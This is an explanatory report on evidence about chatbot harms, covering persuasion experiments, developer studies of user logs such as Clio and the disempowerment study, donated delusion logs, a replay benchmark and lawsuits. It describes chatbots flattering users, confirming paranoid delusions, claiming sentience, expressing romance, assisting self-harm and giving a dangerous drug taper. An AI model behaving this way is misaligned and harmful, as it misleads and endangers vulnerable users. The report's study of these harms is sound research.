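*AI’s hidden bias* (Yale University, 2026) describes a Yale study of the summaries that popular chatbots write in response to simple questions about historical events. Reading the summaries shifted people's social and political opinions, although nobody had asked the chatbots to persuade. Dolan (2026) writes in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* that the shifts were subtle and occurred even when the summaries were factually accurate. Fact-checking would therefore not catch this kind of influence.

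Some experiments fall between deliberate persuasion and ordinary advice because the researchers slanted a chatbot that presented itself as a helper. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 people decided whether to change American defence spending. Those whose chatbot framed the issue around particular values made significantly different choices from those whose chatbot was neutral. In a University of Washington study of 299 Republicans and Democrats, biased versions of ChatGPT also swayed opinions, partly on obscure issues about which many participants may have had no firm view (GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection* describes the design). Neither study shows how slanted commercial assistants are.

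Even a small slant could change many votes if enough people use the chatbot. Suppose 10 million voters consult a chatbot that leans one way, and the effect remaining after a month is 0.25 points, a twentieth of the 5 points in the earlier example. That would change 25,000 people's opinions and, on the same assumption about voting, 5,000 votes, fifty times as many as the million texts did. If different chatbots lean in different directions, much of the effect would cancel out. The result also depends on what people would have read otherwise, since a partisan website might have swayed them more.

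Little is known about how many voters ask chatbots about politics. Evertune, an AI marketing platform, estimated that people ask chatbots 650,000 political questions a week, in research commissioned by a Democratic-aligned public relations firm (NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems*). That seems low next to ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of weekly users, and a count of prompts doesn't measure how many people asked them or how the answers affected those people.

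### Overstated or unmeasured

Chen and colleagues concluded in 2025 that chatbots did not pose a substantially greater threat of mass persuasion than existing methods, mainly because few people could be induced to talk to them. The low response rates of 2026 support that conclusion for campaign chatbots, even though the models have become more persuasive. Fears of mass manipulation through a single conversation with a stranger's chatbot look overstated.

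This reassurance doesn't extend to the assistants that people use every day. The experiments mostly measure a single conversation with a model instructed to persuade, and they don't track how people vote after choosing to consult a chatbot about an election. The Yale study doesn't measure this either, because the small effects it found came from reading fixed summaries. The risk from everyday use is largely unmeasured and could be negligible or substantial.

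Campaigns could cheaply learn more about the effects of their own chatbots. A campaign that plans to text a million voters could leave out a random 100,000 and survey both sets of voters after the election. Because about 1% of recipients enter a conversation, the surveys would have to be very large to detect any effect. Outsiders can check a general assistant's answers for a slant, but measuring the effect on its users' opinions would require a trial that only the provider can run.

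## Developers' studies of their own users' conversations

Developers can study how people use a chatbot without recruiting participants, because they already hold the conversations. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published studies of their logs. Privacy is an obstacle, because people tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and trouble at work, and few would expect a researcher to read what they wrote. Researchers also couldn't read every message, since users send millions a day.

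### How Clio turns chats into statistics

Anthropic's solution is Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a system in which a language model reads the conversations and analysts see only grouped results. Clio samples conversations and records a few attributes of each. Software can count the turns. For attributes such as what the user wanted done, a model writes a short summary and is instructed to leave out private details. A long exchange about a failing marriage might become "asks whether to separate from a spouse".

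Clio then converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings are close together. The k-means algorithm sorts the summaries into groups by assigning each one to the nearest group centre, recalculating the centres and repeating. A model reads samples from each group and writes a title and a description. Because there can be thousands of groups, Clio arranges them under broader headings, so an analyst can start at "writing assistance" and work down to a narrower group, such as requests for help with a dark comedy.

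Before analysts see anything, Clio discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any group whose description still contains private information. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, no group with private information got through. But Tamkin and colleagues offer no mathematical guarantee of privacy, and a later paper, *CLIOPATRA* (2026), is about extracting private information from such summaries.

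Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a large developer could afford to look for harms this way every week.

### Where errors enter

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial chats whose subjects they knew in advance. It reconstructed the mix of subjects with 94% accuracy, against 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are probably messier than these model-written ones. The summarising model can miss sarcasm or invent details, k-means clustering works poorly on unusual topics, and a group's title may fit most of its conversations but not all. Tamkin and colleagues therefore treat Clio's results as leads that need checking, and warn that it can't prove a pattern is absent.

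The privacy protections also hide rare harms. Suppose Clio discards every group with fewer than 50 conversations. A pattern that occurs once in 50,000 conversations would appear about 20 times in a sample of a million and drop out of the results. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, it would still occur about 2,000 times.

When Anthropic's safety staff look for abuse, they use a less restricted version without the size threshold or the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised people can trace results to individual accounts. The company can therefore see patterns that its published studies would leave out to protect privacy, which is a defensible reason.

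### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues applied Clio to a broader harm that includes sycophancy. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, value judgements are not authentically their own, or actions conflict with their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince this person that the forest is worthless scrubland, push them to rank jobs above wildlife against their own values, or draft a public comment that misstates their position.

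A transcript rarely shows what someone values or what they did after closing the chat, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning that a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. A chatbot that confirms a user's delusion creates severe potential for "reality distortion" even if the user ignores what it says. The researchers counted disempowerment as *actualised* only if the conversation contained signs that it had happened, such as a user reporting that they had acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message the chatbot wrote.

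The sample consisted of 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each of the remaining 110,233 on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe". It also rated conditions that might increase the danger, including the user's attachment to the chatbot and the user's vulnerability, for example during a mental health crisis.

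| Finding | Share of all conversations | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Severe user vulnerability | 0.3% | 1 in 300 |
| Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% | 1 in 1,300 |
| Actualised reality distortion | 0.048% | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actualised action distortion | 0.018% | 1 in 5,600 |
| Actualised value judgement distortion | None detected | |

The researchers looked for actualised harm in moderate cases as well as severe ones, so dividing the actualised figure by the figure for severe potential would not give the proportion of severe cases that resulted in actualised harm.

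Rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of traffic. A developer could therefore lower its overall rate by attracting more programmers, without making the chatbot any safer for people who ask about their relationships.

Reality distortion was mostly sycophancy, and outright invention was rare. In one group of conversations, users described being watched or stalked, and Claude treated coincidences and technical glitches as proof, using words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Users typically asked for this validation and built on it, so their claims grew during the conversation. In the actualised cases, some users had ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of such beliefs, and most still held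 them. Others had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me".

### From 0.076% to 76,000 conversations a day

Sharma and colleagues apply such rates to a hypothetical chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. At a rate of 0.00076, 76,000 of those conversations would have severe reality distortion potential, and about 300,000 would involve severe vulnerability. The calculation assumes that the chatbot and its users resemble Claude and its users. It also counts conversations rather than people, so one person in a long crisis might be counted several times in a day.

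The bigger uncertainty is the accuracy of the ratings. The 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 conversations in the sample. To validate the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus 4.5 matched 74% of these labels exactly and came within one step on 96%. This agreement is respectable, but 50 conversations are too few to show how often the model rates an acceptable conversation as severe. If it did so in only 1 of every 200 conversations that passed the screening, about 550 of the 1,140 severe cases would be wrongly rated, and the 76,000 would fall to about 39,000. The count probably also misses some severe cases, because the screening model wrongly excluded about 12% of the moderate and severe cases in a separate check.

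Among the conversations in which users appeared to treat Claude as their master, 15 to 20 were obvious errors, with phrases like "Problem solved, my master" appearing in computer code or in Claude's own replies. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise. Their margin of error for actualised reality distortion, 0.045% to 0.052%, accounts only for chance variation in the sample, not for mistakes in classification.

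The researchers consider the actualised figures a likely lower bound, because people seldom return to a chat to report a regret and may never recognise a false belief. A lower bound is plausible if the classifier raises few false alarms, but the researchers had only a handful of confirmed examples to check it against. They had no confirmed examples for value judgements, so the classifier's finding no cases there is very weak evidence that none existed.

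### User approval and the increase during 2025

Anthropic deletes ordinary chats after a limited period but keeps chats longer if users rate them with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. To study changes over time, Sharma and colleagues therefore classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025.

Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which a user had apparently adopted a false belief. Approval was below average only when users showed signs that their value judgements or actions had actually been distorted, and those signs often included regret. OpenAI saw a similar pattern in April 2025, when thumbs ratings favoured a flattering model. But the ratings come only from users who chose to leave one, and nobody knows how the same users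 would have rated a more careful answer.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether Anthropic's training encourages disempowering answers. The training uses a preference model, a type of reward model, that favours helpful, honest and harmless answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. The researchers then had the preference model pick the best answer from progressively larger sets. The share of disempowering answers among those picked hardly changed as the sets grew. On these prompts, the preference model neither favoured such answers, as users appear to, nor discouraged them.

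The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose during the year, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 shortly before. The new models could be part of the cause, but a change in the model alone should have produced a sudden jump, and the increase took several months. People also talked to Claude more about high-risk subjects, but this can't fully explain the rise, because rates increased within those subjects too.

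The rate of risky conversations among those rated may have risen because users became more willing to confide in Claude, or because different people were leaving ratings. It may also have risen because better models drew fewer complaints about plain errors. Suppose 20 of 1,000 rated conversations are risky and 500 are complaints about such errors. If a better model eliminates those errors and the complaints disappear, 20 of the remaining 500 conversations are risky, so the rate doubles from 2% to 4% although the number of risky conversations is unchanged. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations, and suspect that several contributed.

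### Sycophancy in personal guidance

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a narrower study, measured sycophancy directly. Researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept those from unique users, about 639,000. One classifier identified 37,657 in which someone asked what to do in their personal life. Another assessed whether Claude was willing to disagree, held its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly.

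Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. Relationships were the subject of 12% of the guidance conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones. Often Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side, or helped the user read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

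Claude was also sycophantic more often when users pushed back (18%) than when they didn't (9%). Users pushed back most often about relationships.

Anthropic used the patterns of pushback to write artificial conversations for training its next models. It then had the new models continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and the rate also fell in other areas. The researchers caution that much else changed between the models, so they can't say how much the new training data contributed. The test conversations may also have favoured the new models, since earlier models had already failed on them.

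The grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it may share blind spots with the Claude models it judged. Staff checked a small number of grades by hand, using conversations that users had agreed to share. The researchers could not see whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead.

### Emotional use of ChatGPT

In OpenAI's main log study, Phang and colleagues from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab wrote 25 automated classifiers for signs of emotional use, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. In a preliminary sample of 398,707 conversations, most of these signs appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice chats as in text chats. Such data can easily mislead readers, in this case into concluding that a human-sounding voice draws people into an emotional relationship.

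The four-week trial led by Fang, which had no control group, tested whether using voice leads to more emotional conversations. Of 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, practical or open-ended conversation. They found no clear evidence that voice made conversations more emotional. People who want emotional contact probably choose voice, which would explain why voice users had more emotional conversations in the logs.

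The researchers also ran the classifiers on more than 3 million conversations from ordinary use of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. To study heavy users, they listed each day the 1,000 people who had sent the most voice messages and followed everyone who ever appeared on the list. Even among these users, emotional use was concentrated in a small minority. Among about 6,000 who mostly spoke English, the majority showed most of the signs rarely or never, for example in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The top tenth showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

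Unlike Sharma and colleagues, Phang and colleagues followed the same people over time, for up to three months, because OpenAI could link conversations to accounts. The signs stayed level or declined for most users but increased for a small group. The researchers could not tell from the logs whether the chatbot caused the increase or something had happened in the person's life. In later work on sensitive conversations, OpenAI still describes recognising risks that emerge only over time as a "difficult, long-term challenge".

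In the trial, people who used ChatGPT more tended to socialise less and report more dependence by the end. The correlation between time spent and the change in socialising was −0.22, so time spent accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change. The researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use, and those who socialised less at the start later used the chatbot slightly more. Heavy use could therefore cause isolation, result from it, or both.

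Phang and colleagues tried to check the classifiers against what users said about themselves. They received 4,076 survey responses, but only about 400 came from users whose conversations they could analyse. Those who called ChatGPT a friend showed more signs of emotional use. This is some evidence that the classifiers detect real emotional use, though people who answer a pop-up survey may not be typical.

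### Estimates of users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated the percentage of ChatGPT users who show signs of a crisis or of emotional reliance in a given week. The last column below applies these percentages to 800 million weekly users, about the number ChatGPT had at the time.

| Possible sign of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
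| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The message figure for suicide also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Some people belong in more than one row, so adding the rows would count them more than once. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports over 1.35 million people with suicidal planning or intent because it applies the October percentage to a later total of 900 million users.

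These are estimates of how many people express distress to ChatGPT, not of how many it harms. Many would have been suicidal or psychotic even if they had never used it, and some may have received useful help.

OpenAI acknowledges that it accepts some false positives to catch more real cases, but its announcement doesn't give the number of false positives. The company warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve and that future figures may not be comparable, so an apparent rise or fall next year could come from a new definition.

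OpenAI's percentages also aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's, because OpenAI counts users and Anthropic counts conversations. Someone who mentions suicide in one of twenty conversations in a week counts fully in a rate per user, but adds only one case in twenty to a rate per conversation. For the same behaviour, OpenAI's method would normally produce the higher percentage.

None of these studies covers Google's Gemini, Meta AI, xAI's Grok or Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters. Sharma and colleagues expect rates to vary widely between providers because models behave differently and attract different users. A companionship service could easily have a much higher rate of attachment than Claude, where much of the traffic is programming. Sharma's and Phang's teams have published their classifier prompts, so the other companies could run the same measurements on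 their own logs.

### The argument from incentives

Developers' published studies of their own users' conversations probably make chatbots look safer than they are. Only the developer can see these conversations, and it decides which findings to publish. Those findings can lead to lawsuits and lost customers. Other researchers cite company papers heavily, so any such bias would spread well beyond the companies.

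The first premise is mostly true. Users can give researchers their own chat histories, but outsiders cannot draw a random sample of everyone's. Developers sometimes share a little data. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised patterns of users' requests for its tests of chatbots in mental health crises, according to РБК-Україна's *Провал захисту ШІ*, a Ukrainian summary of an Axios report. Transluce found that most models would still help with indirect requests, such as writing a farewell letter. The companies helped with a study that criticised chatbots like theirs, but they chose what to share.

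Outside co-authors are a weaker safeguard than they seem. Two of the disempowerment study's four authors were from other institutions and supervised the work, but Sharma, at Anthropic, designed and ran all the analysis. Automated classifiers read the transcripts, so few people, even at Anthropic, could have noticed the classifiers' mistakes.

Fear of liability may discourage developers from studying their users' conversations or publishing what they find. NPR reports that families have sued AI companies over suicides that followed long exchanges with chatbots, and a company's own study could help such a family show that the company knew about a danger. But a company that found a problem and fixed it can also present the study as evidence of care, and a court may be no more lenient toward a company that avoided looking. Tamkin and colleagues write that developers also face "competitive pressures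 not to release usage data", even when releasing it would serve the public, because the data reveals information about their customers.

The third premise is true of all the log studies here, but a company's control over publication does not prove that it has suppressed anything. The clearest precedent comes from social media, where in 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked internal research that included findings that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. The closest parallel at a chatbot developer is less serious, because it involved a staff judgement about a product rather than a finished study that the company withheld. Reporters revealed that OpenAI's Model Behavior team had discussed sycophancy before the April 2025 launch, while the company's own account gave a milder version.

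### Unflattering results that developers published

Much of the evidence in this section is unfavorable to the developers that published it. Sharma and colleagues reported that users liked risky conversations more than average ones, and that risk rose soon after two of Anthropic's releases. Anthropic reported that Claude was sycophantic in a quarter of conversations about relationships. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged only 31% of conversations in one group of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that the version of GPT-5 released in August had met the company's standards in only 27% of a set of deliberately difficult conversations about mental health.

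These disclosures show that companies don't hide everything damaging, but several were published together with a remedy. OpenAI reported the 27% alongside the new version's 92%. In the same announcement, it released its estimates of users in distress and reported that unsatisfactory answers had fallen by 65% to 80%. Anthropic published its figure for relationships when it reported that its latest model had halved the problem. A company has more reason to reveal a fault it can claim to have corrected than one it can't. The disempowerment study is the strongest counterexample, because it reported an increase that Anthropic could neither explain nor claim to have reversed.

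A developer that publishes some bad news may also be holding back more. Suppose a developer completes ten log studies, five reassuring and five troubling, and publishes all the reassuring ones but only two of the troubling ones. Readers would see two troubling results out of seven, or 29%, when the true share is half. They might also take the two troubling studies as evidence that the company hides nothing.

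Selective publication is less of a concern for damaging findings. A company that wants to look good has little reason to invent a 25% rate of sycophancy, so such a result is fairly credible evidence that a problem exists, subject to the usual classification errors. A reassuring result deserves more caution, as does a company's silence about a subject it could study for a few hundred dollars. OpenAI and MIT registered their questions for the ChatGPT trial in advance, so outsiders can check whether the published results answer them. To judge how selective the log studies are, outsiders would need a similar record of every analysis a developer began, including unpublished ones.

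## Donated chat logs and case reports

Donated chat logs, clinical case reports and court filings do not depend on what developers choose to publish. Most of the people they describe came to the attention of researchers, doctors or lawyers because something had gone wrong.

### Nineteen people with delusions

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed the chat logs of 19 people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The researchers prefer the term "AI delusions" to "AI psychosis", which journalists often use, because psychosis is a wider condition that can include hallucinations and disorganised thinking. A delusion is a fixed belief that a person keeps despite evidence against it.

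Some participants answered an online survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit community for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. The researchers excluded logs that were not in English, that they could not process, or that contained no sign of delusions. Because of that last exclusion, the study can't show what share of people who report harm are deluded. For some participants, journalists had already confirmed the events described in the logs.

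The logs contain 391,562 messages, and several cover more than two years. Two people supplied almost half of the messages, so percentages calculated across all messages largely reflect a few people's conversations.

After reading samples, the team drew up 53 labels, or codes, for recurring features and reduced them to 28. Each code applies to a single message, for example "the user expresses suicidal thoughts". Google's Gemini 3 Flash model read every message with the three before it and scored each code's fit from 0 to 10. For most codes, a score of 7 or more counted as a match.

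Gemini labeled 15.5% of user messages as showing delusional thinking and 21.2% of chatbot messages as presenting the chatbot as sentient. Both figures may be too high. In a check of 280 randomly chosen messages, each tested for one code, Gemini found 49 matches, while a majority vote of human raters found 25. The check pooled all the codes, so it can't be used to correct any single percentage. For the most sensitive codes, two researchers read every message Gemini had flagged and confirmed 69 of 81 for suicidal thoughts and 82 of 133 for violent thoughts.

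### Which behaviours occurred together

The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages, but this category includes restating what the user has just said, which any attentive listener does. More worryingly, the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of messages. A typical reply rephrased an idea, praised it as unique and extended it. When one user brought up articles and friends' accounts that contradicted a belief about sentient AI, the chatbot dismissed them.

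After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. After either side expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Expressing romantic interest may keep people talking, but someone already absorbed in a chatbot is probably more likely both to express it and to stay, and we can't tell these explanations apart from the logs alone.

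Individual logs show how a delusion developed. One person wrote a screenplay with the chatbot, grew attached to a recurring character, and had the chatbot play that character. The person fell in love after it wrote love letters. Another discussed physics with the chatbot, received a faulty explanation, and concluded that they had invented a way to see the future. They then decided to notify space agencies.

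When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot acknowledged their feelings in 66% of cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56%. In about 10%, it encouraged or assisted self-harm. For violent thoughts, the paper contains two rates of encouragement, 33% and 17%. The 17% may be a mix-up with the rate at which the chatbot discouraged violence, 16.7%. One participant came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AI and that its employees had to die. This person died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

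The study has no comparison group, so nobody knows how often the same chatbots flattered users or claimed sentience in equally long conversations with people who stayed well. If the chatbots did so just as often, these behaviours alone can't explain why these 19 people became deluded. Moore and colleagues therefore present their codes as a description of the cases and warn against using them to diagnose a conversation as delusional. Where the researchers could identify the model, 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's main model for much of the period, so its large share is not evidence that it was more dangerous than other models.

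### Replaying the logs to newer models

Many of the same researchers then turned the logs into a test that developers can run before release, because it needs no live users. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) cut the logs of 18 participants into stretches of up to 20 messages, which gave 589 different conversation histories. The model under test replies to each user message in turn, each time seeing the original conversation up to that point, with the old chatbot's earlier replies instead of its own. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 grades each reply for one of 16 behaviours.

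For four of these behaviours, the table gives the share of replies that showed each one. The researchers chose stretches of conversation in which the original chatbot had shown a behaviour especially often, so the figures describe performance at difficult moments, not in ordinary use.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Claimed or implied sentience | Expressed romantic interest | Discouraged self-harm |
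|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85% | 81% | 91% | 28% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 37% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1% | 14% | 21% | 70% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12% | 24% | 11% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12% | 27% | 31% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 56% | 58% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32% | 50% | 59% | 37% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9% | 11% | 11% | 6% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62% | 66% | 72% | 37% |

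Larger and newer models did not always do better. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed romantic interest about three times as often as the smaller Haiku 4.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro endorsed far fewer delusions than Gemini 2.5 Pro but expressed romantic interest just as often. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba, seldom did anything harmful but almost never discouraged self-harm.

When the researchers ran GPT-4o again, it did much better than the original chatbots, although most of the original replies came from GPT-4o. Part of the reason is selection, since a second attempt at the original chatbots' worst moments would probably look better even if nothing had changed. The original chatbots may also have drawn on memory of earlier conversations, which the test leaves out. The tested version also dates from November 2024, before the spring 2025 updates that Altman called too sycophantic.

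The rerun is therefore a fairer baseline for newer models than the original logs. GPT-5.4 still did much better than the rerun, endorsing delusions in 1% of replies compared with 37%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 did worse than the rerun, although they appear better when compared with the original logs.

Longer conversations made GPT-5.4 less safe. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30% to 41%. *ChatGPT accused in the suicide of a young man* (News, 2025) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safety training can weaken during long conversations. The standard test probably understates the problem because it is limited to 20 messages. Moore and colleagues set that limit because they could not reliably remove personal details from longer histories.

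Like OpenAI's replay method, the test can't show how the user would have reacted to a better reply. The histories also come from only 18 people, and a developer with millions of conversations could build a much broader test in the same way.

### Companion chatbots over weeks and months

For *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) started with 553 conversations that users of Replika and Character.AI had donated. They removed very short ones and role-play unconnected with the user's real identity, which left 145. They compared these with 386 conversations from a separate study, in which 110 people talked to a chatbot built on GPT-4.1 each week for four weeks.

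A language model sorted user messages into five states, such as distress over an outside event or inner distress, and chatbot replies into seven types, such as advice, validation or a follow-up question. The researchers then estimated how likely each chatbot was to give each type of reply in each state. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from a system's choices to the rewards that would explain them. The method predicted replies about as well as simple counting overall, but it did better for states with little data.

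When users expressed inner distress, GPT-4.1 was 25 percentage points more likely than Character.AI to offer advice and 30 points more likely than Replika, which mostly asked questions. Character.AI had no dominant response, perhaps because its users talk to many different characters. The participants and settings also differed, so the contrast can't be attributed to the products alone.

Over the four weeks, the probability that GPT-4.1 would answer inner distress with a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week. It increasingly set limits or referred people elsewhere. Chu and colleagues interpret this as a gradual withdrawal from users who need engagement. But this chatbot remembered earlier sessions, so it may have needed to ask less by the fourth week. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need to check whether the users who received fewer questions fared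 worse.

Surveys can follow people for longer. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. They asked how intensively people used the chatbots, whether they used them for companionship, and how much they confided in them. They also asked about well-being, including life satisfaction, loneliness and social support.

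People who were more engaged in the first survey tended to be more engaged in the second, and those who were more engaged in the second reported lower well-being. This indirect link was very small (0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations), and engagement in the first survey had no significant direct link with later well-being. More engaged users also spent less time with other people in person, which could explain much of the association.

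The study's design does not establish the order of events. Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people only in the second survey, alongside chatbot use and well-being, so they could not tell whether anyone's social contact had fallen. Someone who became unhappy during the year might have withdrawn from friends and then turned to a chatbot. The researchers adjusted for well-being at the start, but that doesn't account for changes between the surveys.

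Dropout was also high, at 62.9%, largely because many participants had left the recruitment website. Participants who had used the chatbots more intensively and those with higher well-being were less likely to return, and the statistical correction may not have removed all of the resulting bias. The survey is useful evidence that heavy use and low well-being go together over a year, but weak evidence that one causes the other.

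### Psychiatric case reports

Doctors know things about a patient that a chat log rarely contains, such as a diagnosis, earlier episodes or current medication. Moore and colleagues cite two clinical reports in their study of chat logs. Pierre and colleagues described one patient whose psychosis, according to the report's title, was "new-onset". Olsen and colleagues reviewed a large sample of psychiatrists' notes and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot might have played a harmful role.

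Neither team analysed the patients' conversations, so these reports and the donated logs have opposite strengths and weaknesses. The 38 cases also can't be used to calculate a rate, because a chatbot will normally appear in the notes only if the patient mentioned it or the doctor asked, and many doctors may not have thought to ask. Where clinicians noted that a chatbot may have contributed, they were recording a suspicion, which may be well founded but does not establish cause.

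### Chat records in court

Court filings can combine a person's conversations with medical and police records, but each side's lawyers select what to quote. This selection matters in the case of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16 and whose parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their lawyer points out that ChatGPT answered his questions about methods over several months and offered to help with a farewell letter. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT directed him to help more than 100 times in nine months, that he got around its safeguards, and that he had a history of depression and took medication that could worsen suicidal thoughts, according to Ferra.ru's Russian report *OpenAI попыталась оправдаться за доведение подростка до суицида их ботом ChatGPT*.

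Both descriptions of the conversations could be accurate. Many appropriate replies do not make up for one that helped him die, but even such a reply doesn't prove that he would otherwise have lived. Ferra.ru reports that a jury will hear the case.

Causation is easier to check in the case of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with severe epilepsy. Her parents allege that GPT-4o gave her a schedule for stopping her anti-seizure drug in about 25 days. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* reports that she expressed concern about the plan at least 158 times and that, according to her parents' complaint, the level of the drug in her body after death was about a fifth of the usual minimum. The medical examiner attributed her death to epilepsy. People with epilepsy can die suddenly for other reasons, but investigators can compare the dated advice with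 a measured drug level, and no such measurement exists for a belief. The parents sued in October 2026, and no court has ruled on their allegations.

The number of lawsuits has grown quickly. Seven more plaintiffs sued OpenAI in November 2025, and Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several families, announced three further suits in October 2026. Two of the three concern psychosis that allegedly developed over several months of use, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026). The father of Jonathan Gavalas has made a similar claim against Google, alleging that Gemini pressed his son to take his own life, as IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Told Woman She Had to Die* reports.

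State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026 and later asked the court to stop the company from developing new models without outside supervision. That request was still pending when Știrile ProTV's *Marile companii de IA, date în judecată*, a Romanian report based on Reuters, appeared. On 14 October, eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while exposing children and other vulnerable users to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*).

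Some of the disputes are about a company's duties rather than the cause of the harm. In November 2026, OpenAI told a federal court hearing suits over a mass shooting in Canada that it should not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities of credible threats (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). A decision on that question could change what companies must do without settling whether a chatbot influenced the attacker.

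### Stein-Erik Soelberg and the rival explanations

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, lawyers for his estate claim that ChatGPT told him he was not crazy, that he had computer chips in his brain, and that his mother was spying on him and had tried to kill him. His estate is suing OpenAI in federal court, and hers is suing in a California state court, which has combined her case with a dozen others. In April 2026 the federal judge allowed both suits to continue in parallel, a procedural decision that did not address whether ChatGPT caused the deaths.

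**Prior illness.** Soelberg had divorced in 2018 and struggled with alcohol abuse. Heavy drinking can contribute to paranoia. Delusions about hostile machines also long predate chatbots; by 1919, psychiatrists were describing patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them. Even his estate's lawyers write that he was "more than ready to believe" in the world ChatGPT described. If illness were the whole explanation, his medical history or his family's recollections should show the same fears before he discussed them with ChatGPT.

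A person who is becoming paranoid may sleep less, avoid friends and spend more time with a chatbot that never objects. Long conversations could then be a result of the illness rather than its cause. Dated messages would help by showing whether the person's chatbot use increased before or after other people noticed a change.

One possible explanation is that ChatGPT strengthened his beliefs or added to them. The best evidence would be passages where ChatGPT talked him out of a doubt he had expressed, or was the first to mention a new enemy. The estate alleges that ChatGPT gave such replies, and the donated logs show that chatbots have done this with other people. But the estate chose which passages to include in its complaint, so the full log could make ChatGPT's role look larger or smaller.

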